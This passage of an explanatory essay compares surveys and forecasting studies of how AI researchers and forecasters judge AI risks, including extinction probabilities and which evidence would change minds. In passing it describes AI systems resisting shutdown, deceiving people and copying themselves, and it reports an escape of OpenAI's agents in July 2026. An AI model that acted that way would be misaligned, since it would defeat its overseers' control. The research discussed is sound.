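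In a 2024 conference abstract, Bristow and colleagues warn that when opinions line up with group membership, people stereotype each other more easily and conflicts tend to escalate. They want more "surprising validators", people who say publicly when the other side is right. They also propose resolving differences over priorities by assigning separate concerns to separate teams. That would help the teams work without conflict, but someone would still have to decide how to divide the money between them.

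Some critics reject bridge-building altogether, though Bristow and colleagues believe these critics are a minority. Bender disagrees about the facts, writing in the post that OODA Loop republished that "fantasies" inspire one side's fears. Gebru and Torres would still object if both sides agreed on the facts. Many safety researchers have hoped that somebody would eventually build superintelligence safely, but Gebru and Torres want researchers to stop trying to build even AGI. Torres regards superintelligence as an inherently Western and colonial project, so making it obedient would not make it acceptable to Torres.

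How much this conflict matters today depends on what safety researchers want in the meantime. Häggström recalls that, until about 2022, talk of slowing AI down was more or less taboo among them because they feared looking like Luddites. That fits Torres's suspicion. Since then, a growing number have concluded that alignment work is not enough and that companies may have to slow down. Those who want companies to stop until they can show that superintelligence is safe are now asking for the same thing as Gebru and Torres, and they would disagree only if somebody solved alignment. The conflict between helping the worst-off and saving the greatest number is more immediate, because a foundation with a limited budget may face it this year.

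## What surveys of AI researchers found

Several teams have put the disputed questions to AI researchers themselves since 2023, and the two largest surveys seem to contradict each other.

### A 5% risk that few people name

In October 2023 the research organisation AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals the year before. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of the 2,778 who replied. One version of a question, given to 1,321 of them, asked how likely it is that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the human species. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

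The mean is much higher than the median because a minority gave very high answers. Ten researchers who said 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 38 and 80% would produce the same median of 5% and mean of 16.2%. The median is only the answer of the person in the middle, though headlines reported it as researchers seeing a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. About 47% of those who received this version of the question said 10% or more.

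The following summer, researchers at University College London asked a similar group, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted the free-text answers into categories. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, analysed 4,260 survey responses and found that 3.4% of the answers to this question named existential risk. They present this as a corrective to AI safety's attention to speculative, long-term dangers.

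Both results can be true because the questions are different. Suppose 100 researchers each think extinction has a 5% chance but worry most about fake news. The median probability would be 5%, and nobody would name existential risk as their main worry. People may worry most about a smaller harm they consider nearly certain, or about something they have already seen happen.

The AI Impacts survey found the same pattern. It asked 1,345 of its respondents how much concern each of 11 scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information came first, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern, followed by the manipulation of public opinion at 79%. In the peer-reviewed version's ranking (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), unjust discrimination by biased AI is sixth and a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals is seventh, so the best-known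 fears of AI ethics and AI safety are next to each other in the middle of the list.

The combination is still odd, because by the arithmetic of the foundation example in the previous section, a 5% chance of losing eight billion lives outweighs almost anything else on the list. Perhaps most researchers don't decide what to worry about by multiplying probability by harm, or they think the danger is too remote or too hard to influence. They may also mean little more by 5% than "unlikely, but I can't rule it out". The surveys don't show which of these explanations hold, because O'Donovan's team didn't ask people who named another worry how likely they thought extinction was.

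### Dietterich's objection

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take the 2023 survey after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of them came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He objected in particular to questions that required respondents to assume that someone will eventually build a machine that outperforms humans at every task, which not every AI researcher accepts. He thought that almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion. He would have preferred a careful analysis of each risk and of policies to reduce it.

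His complaint about the assumption applies to one important question. AI Impacts asked respondents to suppose that "high-level machine intelligence", machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, will exist. Respondents then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was 5% and the mean was 9%.

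Dietterich's complaint does not apply to the question that produced the mean of 16.2%, because that question did not assume superhuman machines. If the assumption made respondents more alarmed, the question that included it should have produced the higher figure, but it produced the lower one. Having to divide 100% among five outcomes may have held that figure down. The headline median of 5% therefore does not depend on the assumption.

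His claim that respondents were guessing is better supported. AI Impacts gave another 661 people a narrower version of the question, about extinction or disempowerment caused by human inability to control advanced AI. That outcome can't be more likely than extinction or disempowerment from AI by any route, yet the median rose to 10% and the mean to 19.4%. Different people answered the two versions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but mentioning a loss of control seems to have made catastrophe sound more likely.

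The answers about dates were even less stable. Respondents' combined forecast was an even chance that machines would be able to do every *task* better than people by 2047. A separate group was asked about every *occupation* instead, and their combined forecast was an even chance by 2116. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and don't claim to know the cause.

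A related worry is that people who answer "5%" may mean a far smaller number. In another study, college graduates gave extinction estimates almost a million times lower after seeing examples of rare events, such as the chance of dying by lightning, and answering in the form "1 in X". Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts survey, responded in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a long defence of the survey's methods published in October 2025. She argued that somebody who means one in a million and feels obliged to type a whole number would type 0 or 1, and that it is hard to see how they would get to 5. People who had thought a lot about the subject also gave similar or somewhat higher figures, whereas one would expect lower figures if reflection reduced the estimates.

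Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots", worried about who answered the survey. She pointed out that AI Impacts had not invited authors from the ethics conferences FAccT and AIES. She ignored her own invitation, as she generally does when strangers ask her for work, and suspected that people eager to be heard were more likely to reply. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part but regretted it because the survey asked about extinction without saying how it would happen.

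AI Impacts has good evidence against part of the concern that its survey mainly attracted people already worried about AI risk. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress" and offered $50. Of those who answered any questions, 95% finished, so few quit on reaching the questions about extinction. Only 10.3% of respondents had given "a great deal" of thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who had thought about these effects only a little or very little, the median probability of extinction or disempowerment was also 5%, so safety enthusiasts can't be the reason for the headline figure.

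That check doesn't account for people like Dietterich, who declined because they disliked the questions. A tiny informal poll by AI Impacts suggested that opinions of some kind might explain about 10% of refusals, though Grace thinks that unlikely. Even if the poll was right and all of those people would have answered 0%, the median for everyone invited would still be 5%, assuming the other non-respondents resemble the people who replied. With a response rate of 15%, that median would be the answer at about the 45th percentile of the replies. The conclusion holds unless people refused because of their opinions much more often than the poll suggested.

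Grace defends asking researchers for guesses because policy already depends on guesses about the future. People had often assumed that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and the survey shows that this is wrong, even if the numbers are rough. This is a reasonable use of the survey, and a more modest one than the headlines made of it. She also concedes that the wording combines extinction with disempowerment. Some respondents wrote in risks other than extinction, so the median chance respondents gave to everybody dying may be well below 5%.

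### Most worries belong to neither camp

O'Donovan and colleagues call the 2023 survey "framed in ways that undermine the value of its findings". Their own open question avoids suggesting an answer, but it left them to decide how to classify the responses. They created 51 categories and could assign up to three to each response. They put "Rogue AI taking over, human extinction" under existential risk, but "AGI is approaching but we are not ready in terms of safety" under safety. A broader existential risk category would have produced a higher figure than 3.4%.

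The list is still the best evidence available about what researchers worry about when nobody prompts them. These are some of the categories:

| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse (incorrect or inappropriate use) | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Power concentration | 3.9% |
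| Existential risk | 3.4% |

Researchers named bias, the founding concern of AI ethics, as their main worry barely more often than alignment and control. The safety worries, which are existential risk, alignment and control, superintelligent or sentient systems, and human disempowerment, add up to at most 10.4%. The ethics worries, which are bias, inequality, privacy, power concentration, training data, energy use and environmental damage, add up to at most 20%. These are maximums because one answer can appear in several categories. By this rough count, ethics worries are about twice as common as safety worries, and most researchers' main worry falls in neither group.

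Much of the remainder concerns how people will use the technology. Nearly a quarter of the answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. A researcher who fears that criminals will use chatbots doesn't clearly belong on either Gebru's side or Bostrom's. Safety and ethics researchers also both study misinformation, and the pause letter and the reply from Gebru and her Stochastic Parrots co-authors both proposed watermarks against it.

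Answers varied by gender and workplace. Women were twice as likely as men to name bias (8% versus 4%). Researchers in companies were more likely than academics to name hype (7% versus 4%), and almost none of the company researchers named environmental harm.

Respondents' main worries also varied with their beliefs about AGI. The team asked whether AGI is inevitable, without defining it, and 51% agreed, 24% disagreed and the rest were neutral. Of those who thought AGI inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. The sceptics were more likely to name hype (10% against 2%). This fits the view of Bristow and colleagues that the divide stems partly from disagreement about how likely uncontrollable AI is. But the connection is weak, since 95% of those who thought AGI inevitable worried most about something else.

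Privacy is usually an ethics concern, but believers in AGI were more likely than sceptics to name it (5% against 2%). Believers were also much more likely to say that AI should be developed as quickly as possible. Expecting AGI therefore goes with greater fear of catastrophe in some people and enthusiasm for speed in others, so that belief alone doesn't show whether someone is a doomer or an accelerationist.

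### Do opinions come in bundles?

AI Impacts asked AI researchers what pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Accelerationists and their opponents disagree over much the same question, but the researchers' answers did not cluster at the two extremes.

| Preferred pace | Share |
|---|---|
| Much slower | 5% |
| Somewhat slower | 30% |
| Current speed | 27% |
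| Somewhat faster | 23% |
| Much faster | 16% |

The researchers disagreed about direction, with 38% wanting more speed and 35% wanting less. But about 80% chose one of the three middle answers.

Many respondents were both hopeful and worried. About 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Of the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good outcome. Quoting different answers from the same person could make them look like a doomer or a booster.

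AI Impacts also tested whether mentioning bias changed researchers' support for safety research. It asked how much society should prioritise "AI safety research", defined broadly as research aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI, with examples such as making models easier to interpret and studying long-term existential risks. Half the respondents also saw research on finding and reducing bias as an example, which made no detectable difference to their answers. Across both groups, 70% wanted more priority for safety research, up from 49% in 2016. This is mild evidence that few respondents wanted money for one kind of work and resented money for the other, since those who did had a reason to answer the two versions differently. But respondents could easily have skimmed past one example in a list.

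Field makes the strongest claim for two camps in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a survey of 111 people with experience in machine learning. He asked how far they agreed with nine statements. People who thought that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". He calls this outlook "AI as controllable tool". Others expected advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself and thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophe, an outlook he calls "AI as uncontrollable agent".

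Field found sorting, meaning that people's answers to different statements tend to go together. His diagram links any two statements with a correlation above 0.25, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. For example, the view that AGI is too far away to worry about correlates at 0.33 with the view that catastrophic risks are overstated. With two evenly split yes-or-no questions, a correlation of that size would mean that about two-thirds of people held a matching pair of opinions, compared with half if the answers were unrelated and everyone if sorting were complete. So the two outlooks exist as tendencies, and many people mix them.

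His totals show some of the mixing. About 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated. Those figures add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both. The two views are compatible, since a person can think a danger is exaggerated and still want someone to work on it.

The ten safety researchers in Field's survey answered some questions very differently from the other respondents. On a five-point scale where 5 means strong agreement, they averaged 1.3 on whether people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, while academics averaged 2.9. The gap was much smaller on whether researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, where safety researchers averaged 4.7 and academics nearly 4. Ten people are too few to represent a field, and most of these ten came from a single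 fellowship programme in Cambridge that also funded the survey.

### Would reading change their minds?

Field thinks some scepticism about AI safety comes from not knowing the arguments. About 63% of his respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence", or had heard only the name. It is the technical term for Bostrom's argument about why a machine would resist being switched off. Respondents who were less familiar with it were more likely to agree that people can always turn AI off. The difference was large for "scalable oversight", one of the cleaning-robot problems from 2016. Only 15% of those who knew that term well agreed, compared with 41% of the rest.

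Those figures would look the same if the influence ran the other way, because people who already fear AI have more reason to read about it. Field's survey included an experiment that could help to separate the two explanations. He assigned each person at random to one of four short texts:

- an excerpt in which Stuart Russell explains the fear that AI will pursue the wrong objective;
- *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an older warning by Bill Joy that is mostly about other technologies;
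- part of *Situational Awareness*, a vivid account by Leopold Aschenbrenner of what AI may do in the near future;
- a Wired article about blocking malicious uses of AI, which mentions neither AGI nor extinction and served as the comparison.

People rated the nine statements before and after reading. They became slightly more concerned on average, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance, whichever text they read. They found Russell's excerpt the most convincing, but it didn't change their ratings measurably more than the others did.

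Field takes this as a sign that the two outlooks are robust. It also counts a little against his own explanation, since readers who lacked only information should have shifted when they got some. But the test was too weak to settle much. Only 87 of the 111 people reached the last part of the survey, about 22 for each text, so a modest effect could easily have gone unnoticed. They also read only an excerpt, for less than five minutes, which is too little to learn a research field.

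### The largest group is ambivalent

Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard (2025) also studied whether views on AI come in bundles, but with more respondents and without starting from the safety debate. They asked 2,352 scientists who work on AI how they saw its risks and benefits, then used a statistical method to group people with similar patterns of answers. According to a summary by O'Donovan and colleagues, this produced five profiles, which Bao's team also looked for in the general public.

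| Profile | AI scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent (high risks and high benefits) | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Ambiguous | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Positive | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Sceptical | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Indifferent | 0.2% | 3.1% |

The positive and sceptical profiles together contain 30% of the AI scientists surveyed, so most do not fit a division into enthusiasts and critics. The largest group sees both great dangers and great benefits, like the optimists in the AI Impacts survey who gave some probability to extinction.

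That agreement matters because the two teams asked different questions. Bao's profiles show that people can believe in AI's benefits and still take its risks seriously. O'Donovan's respondents were mostly hopeful as well, with 87% saying that the benefits outweigh or balance the risks. The agreement doesn't prove that AI scientists are united, though. Two ambivalent people can disagree fiercely about which risk to address first, and Bao's profiles don't distinguish someone who fears biased hiring software from someone who fears a superintelligence.

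### People who study risk for a living

Specialists in AI risk do most of the arguing in this debate, but general surveys of AI researchers include few of them. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, June 2026) asked 272 people with a record of work on AI's harms to rate 24 kinds of AI risk. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see how the others answered and why, and may then revise their ratings. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025.

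Each expert picked the three risks that concerned them most over the next five years. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, which only 26.8% of experts picked, followed by power centralisation (23.5%), disinformation (22.1%) and dangerous capabilities, such as an AI's ability to deceive people or spread copies of itself (21.6%). If everybody had picked at random, each risk would have received 12.5%, so even the most common choice had only about twice the support expected by chance. If the experts had been split into two camps, their picks would have clustered around two groups of risks, and many other risks would have received few picks.

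The experts also estimated the chance that each of the 24 risks would have catastrophic effects by 2030. Assuming organisations add no new safeguards, the experts put the chance above 10% for 18 risks, with dangerous capabilities the highest at 21.5%. These figures are not comparable with the 5% for extinction, because "catastrophic" effects started at a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or similarly serious harm, such as the global collapse of democracy. Under that definition, a severe enough wave of computer crime could count as catastrophic.

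With "pragmatic" safeguards in place, five risks stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation. The first two worry the safety community most, while people in AI ethics have raised the other three since *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* or the 2023 letters. A panel that thinks mainly about catastrophe thus took both sets of concerns seriously, as one would expect from Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis.

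The experts agreed more about who should address the risks than about which risks were most worrying. For nearly all the risks, they assigned the most responsibility to the developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They assigned little to affected members of the public, though they considered them among the most vulnerable. Gebru's demand that builders be accountable for their products and the pause letter's call for regulators are both compatible with that ranking.

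People who work on AI safety give much higher estimates of the danger, which is unsurprising since they chose to work on it. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers from the existential-risk field answered a survey before a small summit. Their median probability of extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. The median was five times the figure from AI Impacts, even though the AI Impacts question had no time limit.

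Respondents' estimates ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%. Some added that disempowerment need not be a disaster if human values survive it, so they were not all estimating the same event. Even in this group, it is hard to find a "doomer" camp with a shared view of doom.

When asked where the field should put more effort, 43 of the 59 respondents chose AI-enabled takeover by people, such as a permanent authoritarian state. On average, respondents leaned slightly against spending more on takeover by a misaligned AI, the field's original fear. Some had read memos arguing for this shift before they answered, and some may have opposed more spending on misaligned AI because it already gets plenty. Still, the leaders of AI safety were asking for more work on the concentration of power, which the Stochastic Parrots authors had accused the pause letter of ignoring.

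### Who answered, and when

All these results depend on who chose to reply. For example, organisers of a public event on existential risk at Harvard asked the audience a version of the AI Impacts question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median answer before the event was in the 40–60% band and the mean was 50.5%. People who attend such an event differ from people who write machine-learning papers, and neither group's answers are proof of what "people who know about AI" believe.

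| Survey | Who answered | When they answered | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | 2,778 authors from six leading AI venues | October 2023 | 15% |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | 4,260 authors of papers in an online repository | June–July 2024 | 7.6% began it; about 4% gave usable answers |
| Field | 111 people with machine-learning experience, 10 of them safety researchers | Before publication in January 2025 | About 10% |
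| Bao and colleagues | 2,352 AI scientists | Before publication in October 2025 | 8% |
| Saeri and colleagues | 272 specialists in AI risk | September–November 2025 | 20% of 826 tracked invitations; unknown for the rest |
| Summit survey | 59 leaders in existential risk who agreed to share their answers | February 2026 | Unknown |

The two largest teams have argued about these response rates. O'Donovan's London team reports 7.6%, which counts everyone who began the survey. AI Impacts puts the figure at 4%, which is right for the share of invited people whose answers were analysed (4,260 of 99,516, or 4.3%). It adds that the London team reported no effort to measure how non-respondents differed. The London team did not pay respondents, ran the survey only in English, and acknowledges that people interested in such questions were more likely to answer.

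A low response rate biases a survey only if the people who reply think differently from those who don't, and the direction of any bias is hard to guess. An invitation from AI Impacts may attract people who fear extinction, and a questionnaire about responsibility and public engagement may attract people who care about social harms. Each team also had its own view. AI Impacts received money from Open Philanthropy, the effective altruist funder, and O'Donovan's group concludes that policymakers should concentrate on present risks "rather than speculating on future potential risks". Neither fact shows that the figures are wrong. The most trustworthy findings are the ones both surveys support, such as that misinformation is among researchers' main worries.

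Saeri's panel is a poor guide to how worried AI researchers are in general, though it remains useful for comparing one risk with another. Some of its experts nominated themselves through a public form, and others were recommended by colleagues. Except when choosing their top three concerns, they rated only the risks they knew well, and specialists may see more danger in their own subject than others do.

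Survey answers also go out of date, some faster than others. Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds of the AI Impacts survey, the forecast date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years closer, from 2060 to 2047, while the median probability of extinction or disempowerment stayed at 5%. A 2023 survey therefore seems to be a better guide to how worried researchers are now than to when they expect such machines.

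AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024, but a year later Grace was still promising the results. Every survey in the table predates the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 and chief executives' calls that September for slower development. Researchers who in 2024 worried mainly about criminals using AI may now answer O'Donovan's question differently, so it would be worth asking them again.

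## Forecasting tournaments and structured debates between opponents

An AI researcher who answers "5%" on a questionnaire doesn't have to defend that figure to someone who would answer 0.1%. Since 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an organisation that studies prediction, has brought together people with such differing estimates. Participants give probabilities on questions with deadlines and exact conditions, so that others can check the answers later. They also read one another's reasons and may revise their estimates. If people disagree mainly because they haven't heard the other side's arguments, their estimates should move closer together.

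### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, just before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its 169 participants included 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, according to Bridget Williams, who worked with the institute on the results. Superforecasters have an exceptional record in earlier forecasting contests, mostly on geopolitical questions about events up to two years ahead. The experts worked on AI, nuclear war, climate or biological risks.

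The organisers could not wait until 2100 to award prizes for forecasts about that year, so they paid participants for correct forecasts about the next few years, for arguments that persuaded others, and for accurately guessing what the other participants would predict.

The groups were furthest apart on AI. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the figures were 12% and 2.13%.

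Four months of discussion closed almost none of this gap. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their existing views, especially on questions about the distant future, where they would not soon be proved wrong. They note that strong believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the far future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried other people were. This evidence covers only one side, and the superforecasters were just as hard to persuade.

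Participants gave more mundane explanations. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *The Extinction Tournament* quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most. McCluskey thought the organisers had spread the discussion too thinly over 59 questions, and would have preferred to focus on a few, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. He also noticed no participants with substantial expertise in machine learning. Another participant, commenting on the institute's announcement, recalled waiting more than a week for feedback and forgetting the subject in the meantime.

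The expert group was also unusual in that about 42% had attended an effective altruist meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. So the gap between their forecasts may partly be one between people inside and outside that movement. Forecasters who gave high risk estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear war, so some of the disagreement may be about how fragile the world is rather than about AI.

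Alexander had put the chance of AI extinction at 33%. The tournament persuaded him to lower it to between 20% and 25%, still several times the experts' figure. He said that the participants had set him an example by refusing to defer to each other.

### What had happened by 2025

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on these questions. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Experts and superforecasters both did far better than educated members of the public, but individually they did not beat a simple rule that assumes the current trend will continue.

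The experts and the superforecasters made different mistakes.

| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | Gave it an 8.6% chance | Gave it a 2.3% chance |
| Language models reached their actual score on MATH, a test of mathematical problems | Gave it a 21.4% chance | Gave it a 9.3% chance |
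| Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024 | Expected $3.50 | Expected $4.50 |
| Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 | Expected 0.60 million | Expected 0.32 million |

In both fields the specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. This served them well on AI and badly on climate technology.

The institute ranked participants by the accuracy of their forecasts and found that the most accurate quarter was neither clearly more nor clearly less worried about the long-run risks than the rest. Correlations between accuracy and concern were all close to zero. On three years of evidence, neither side can claim that the people with the best judgement agree with it.

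Across four AI benchmarks, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with the experts' 24.6%, so someone who fears AI might discount their low estimate of extinction. But expecting slower progress explains only part of that estimate. McCluskey, as quoted by Astral Codex Ten, describes a survey after the tournament that asked superforecasters to suppose that AGI exists by 2070. Their median estimate of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.38% to 1%, still a third of what the AI experts had said without that assumption.

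### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried people

Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI extinction before, and that a couple of months, split with a dozen other questions, was too short to absorb them. In April and May 2023 the institute partly tested this with a smaller, more demanding study. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the study as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents agree in advance on what evidence ought to change their minds.

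They recruited 11 sceptics from the tournament, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1%. They also recruited 11 people whom they expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%, beginning with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study. Nobody in between took part. The study can therefore explain why the two groups disagree, but it can't show how common either view is.

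The central question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues defined this as human extinction or a collapse that keeps either the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The definition leaves out a future in which billions of people live comfortably under the permanent control of machines, though many safety researchers would also call that an existential catastrophe.

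The sceptics read a long series of essays on why this century might be decisive, and most attended question sessions with AI risk experts. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other side, and each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

At the start, the median sceptic put the risk at 0.10% and the median concerned participant put it at 25%. After eight weeks, the medians were 0.12% and 20%. Six of the concerned participants had lowered their estimates, but three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take the danger seriously after the release of GPT-4. Hardly anyone said the other side's arguments had changed their estimate.

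Misunderstanding doesn't explain the disagreement well. In a survey at the end, each group listed the best arguments for the other side, and the lists largely matched what the other side had written. Both groups' arguments for skepticism included that extinction would require many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for danger is mostly theoretical. Their arguments for concern included that alignment is a difficult technical problem and that commercial incentives discourage caution.

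There was little hostility, either. Seven of the 11 sceptics were satisfied with the other group and one was dissatisfied. Among the concerned participants, six were satisfied and three were not. The organisers had chosen people for being collaborative, and moderators had stepped in when a discussion turned combative, so this shows only that such a debate can be civil.

### What would change their minds

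The participants then looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would shift people's estimates of the risk by 2100. From about 250 ideas, Rosenberg and colleagues picked 33 for quick forecasts and four for longer forecasts. For each, participants estimated how likely the event was and how high they would put the risk if it happened.

The best crux for bringing the groups together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group will conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off outside the laboratory. The calculation for one pair of participants, a sceptic called "Blake" and a concerned participant called "Yael" (both pseudonyms), shows how much the answer should help.

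| | Chance that METR finds this | Risk now | Risk if it does | Risk if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake | 15% | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Gap between them | | 22.7 points | 30.3 points | 19.2 points |

Averaging the pair's odds gives a 22% chance that METR finds these abilities. The expected gap in 2030 is then 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.6 points, roughly one point less than now. Rosenberg and colleagues, who measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale, put the improvement at 1.2 points, or about 5% of the gap. This pair was typical for the question, so even one of the best near-term cruxes would leave about 95% of the disagreement in place. The researchers did not ask what would happen if several surprising events occurred together.

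If METR found the abilities, Blake and Yael would both worry more, but Yael's concern would grow so much more that the gap between them would widen. The convergence comes from the likelier outcome, in which METR finds nothing and Yael moves a little closer to Blake by worrying less.

Sceptics can't expect to change their minds much, for a mathematical reason. Suppose someone puts the risk at 0.1% and thinks there is a chance *p* of seeing evidence that would raise that estimate to 1%. Today's estimate has to be at least *p* × 1%, so *p* can't exceed 10%. Anyone who thinks such evidence is more likely than that should already have a higher estimate.

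The two groups also wanted to know different things. The table gives their median answers to five questions. Before any of these events, one group's median estimate of the risk was 0.1% and the other's was 25%.

| Event by 2030 | Sceptics: chance of it | Sceptics: risk if it happens | Concerned: chance of it | Concerned: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 5% | 1% | 30% | 28% |
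| METR finds the three abilities | 1% | 1% | 25% | 25% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 3% | 0.1% | 20% | 6% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 0.1% | 5% | 2% |
| Two great powers are at war for a year | 2% | 0.2% | 11.5% | 40% |

For each group, the most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. This isn't necessarily tribal, because researchers you trust have probably learned something if they become less worried. But the sceptics would ignore the alignment researchers completely, even if they announced a solution. The concerned group would take it as bad news if the alignment researchers' risk estimates did not halve, so the question about those researchers was likelier to widen the gap between the groups than to narrow it.

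Faster American economic growth, compulsory testing of AI systems and a partisan split over AI are popular topics, but none of them would have changed the median member's estimate of the risk in either group. AI solving new mathematical problems would have had little more effect. The median sceptic would put the risk at 0.12% instead of 0.10%, and the concerned median would fall to 20%. Impressive new abilities are therefore unlikely to reconcile the two groups unless those abilities are dangerous.

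### The next thousand years

The groups' forecasts were much closer when Rosenberg and colleagues asked about the next thousand years instead of the period to 2100. They also counted outcomes short of collapse, including the death of half of humanity and a fall in average well-being below 4 out of 10. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause at least one of these outcomes was 30% among the sceptics and 40% among the concerned group.

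The longer period probably accounts for most of the agreement. Participants also estimated the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. Counting more kinds of disaster raised the sceptics' median tenfold, to 1%, but the other group's was 32%.

Both groups thought powerful AI was likely by 2100. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by then. The groups disagreed about how long people would stay in charge afterwards. The concerned group's median estimate of when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

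This disagreement is mostly about facts and timelines, rather than the values and framing also distinguished earlier. Underlying it, the two sides disagreed about what counts as a sensible starting point. Sceptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many steps. The concerned participants began from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived.

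The sceptics were not complacent despite the 200-fold gap in estimates. One saw no reason to respond differently to a 1% chance and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying, because both "easily cross the threshold of being 'too damn high'". Several others found their own low estimates worryingly high. These sceptics considered p(doom) a poor guide to whether anyone should act.

### A standing panel of experts

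The institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, asks the same people for forecasts every month. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, recruited 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff of leading AI companies and policy specialists, as well as superforecasters and members of the public. They forecast the progress and effects of AI, but the published results include little about extinction.

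Murphy and colleagues separated the spread in a set of forecasts into individuals' own uncertainty and disagreement between them. Suppose two experts forecast what percentage of working hours AI will assist in 2030. One expects 10 and the other 20, each with a standard deviation of 5. The variance due to each person's own uncertainty is 5², or 25. The variance due to disagreement is also 25, because each forecast is 5 away from their average of 15, so each source accounts for half the total variance. If both experts were more confident, with standard deviations of 1, disagreement would account for 96% of the variance.

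The real panel is close to the first case. Across all questions that let people express uncertainty, 49% of the variation came from each person's own uncertainty and 51% from disagreement between people. Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave similar forecasts on average. This doesn't look like two camps of confident opponents, though there could be camps on questions the panel wasn't asked.

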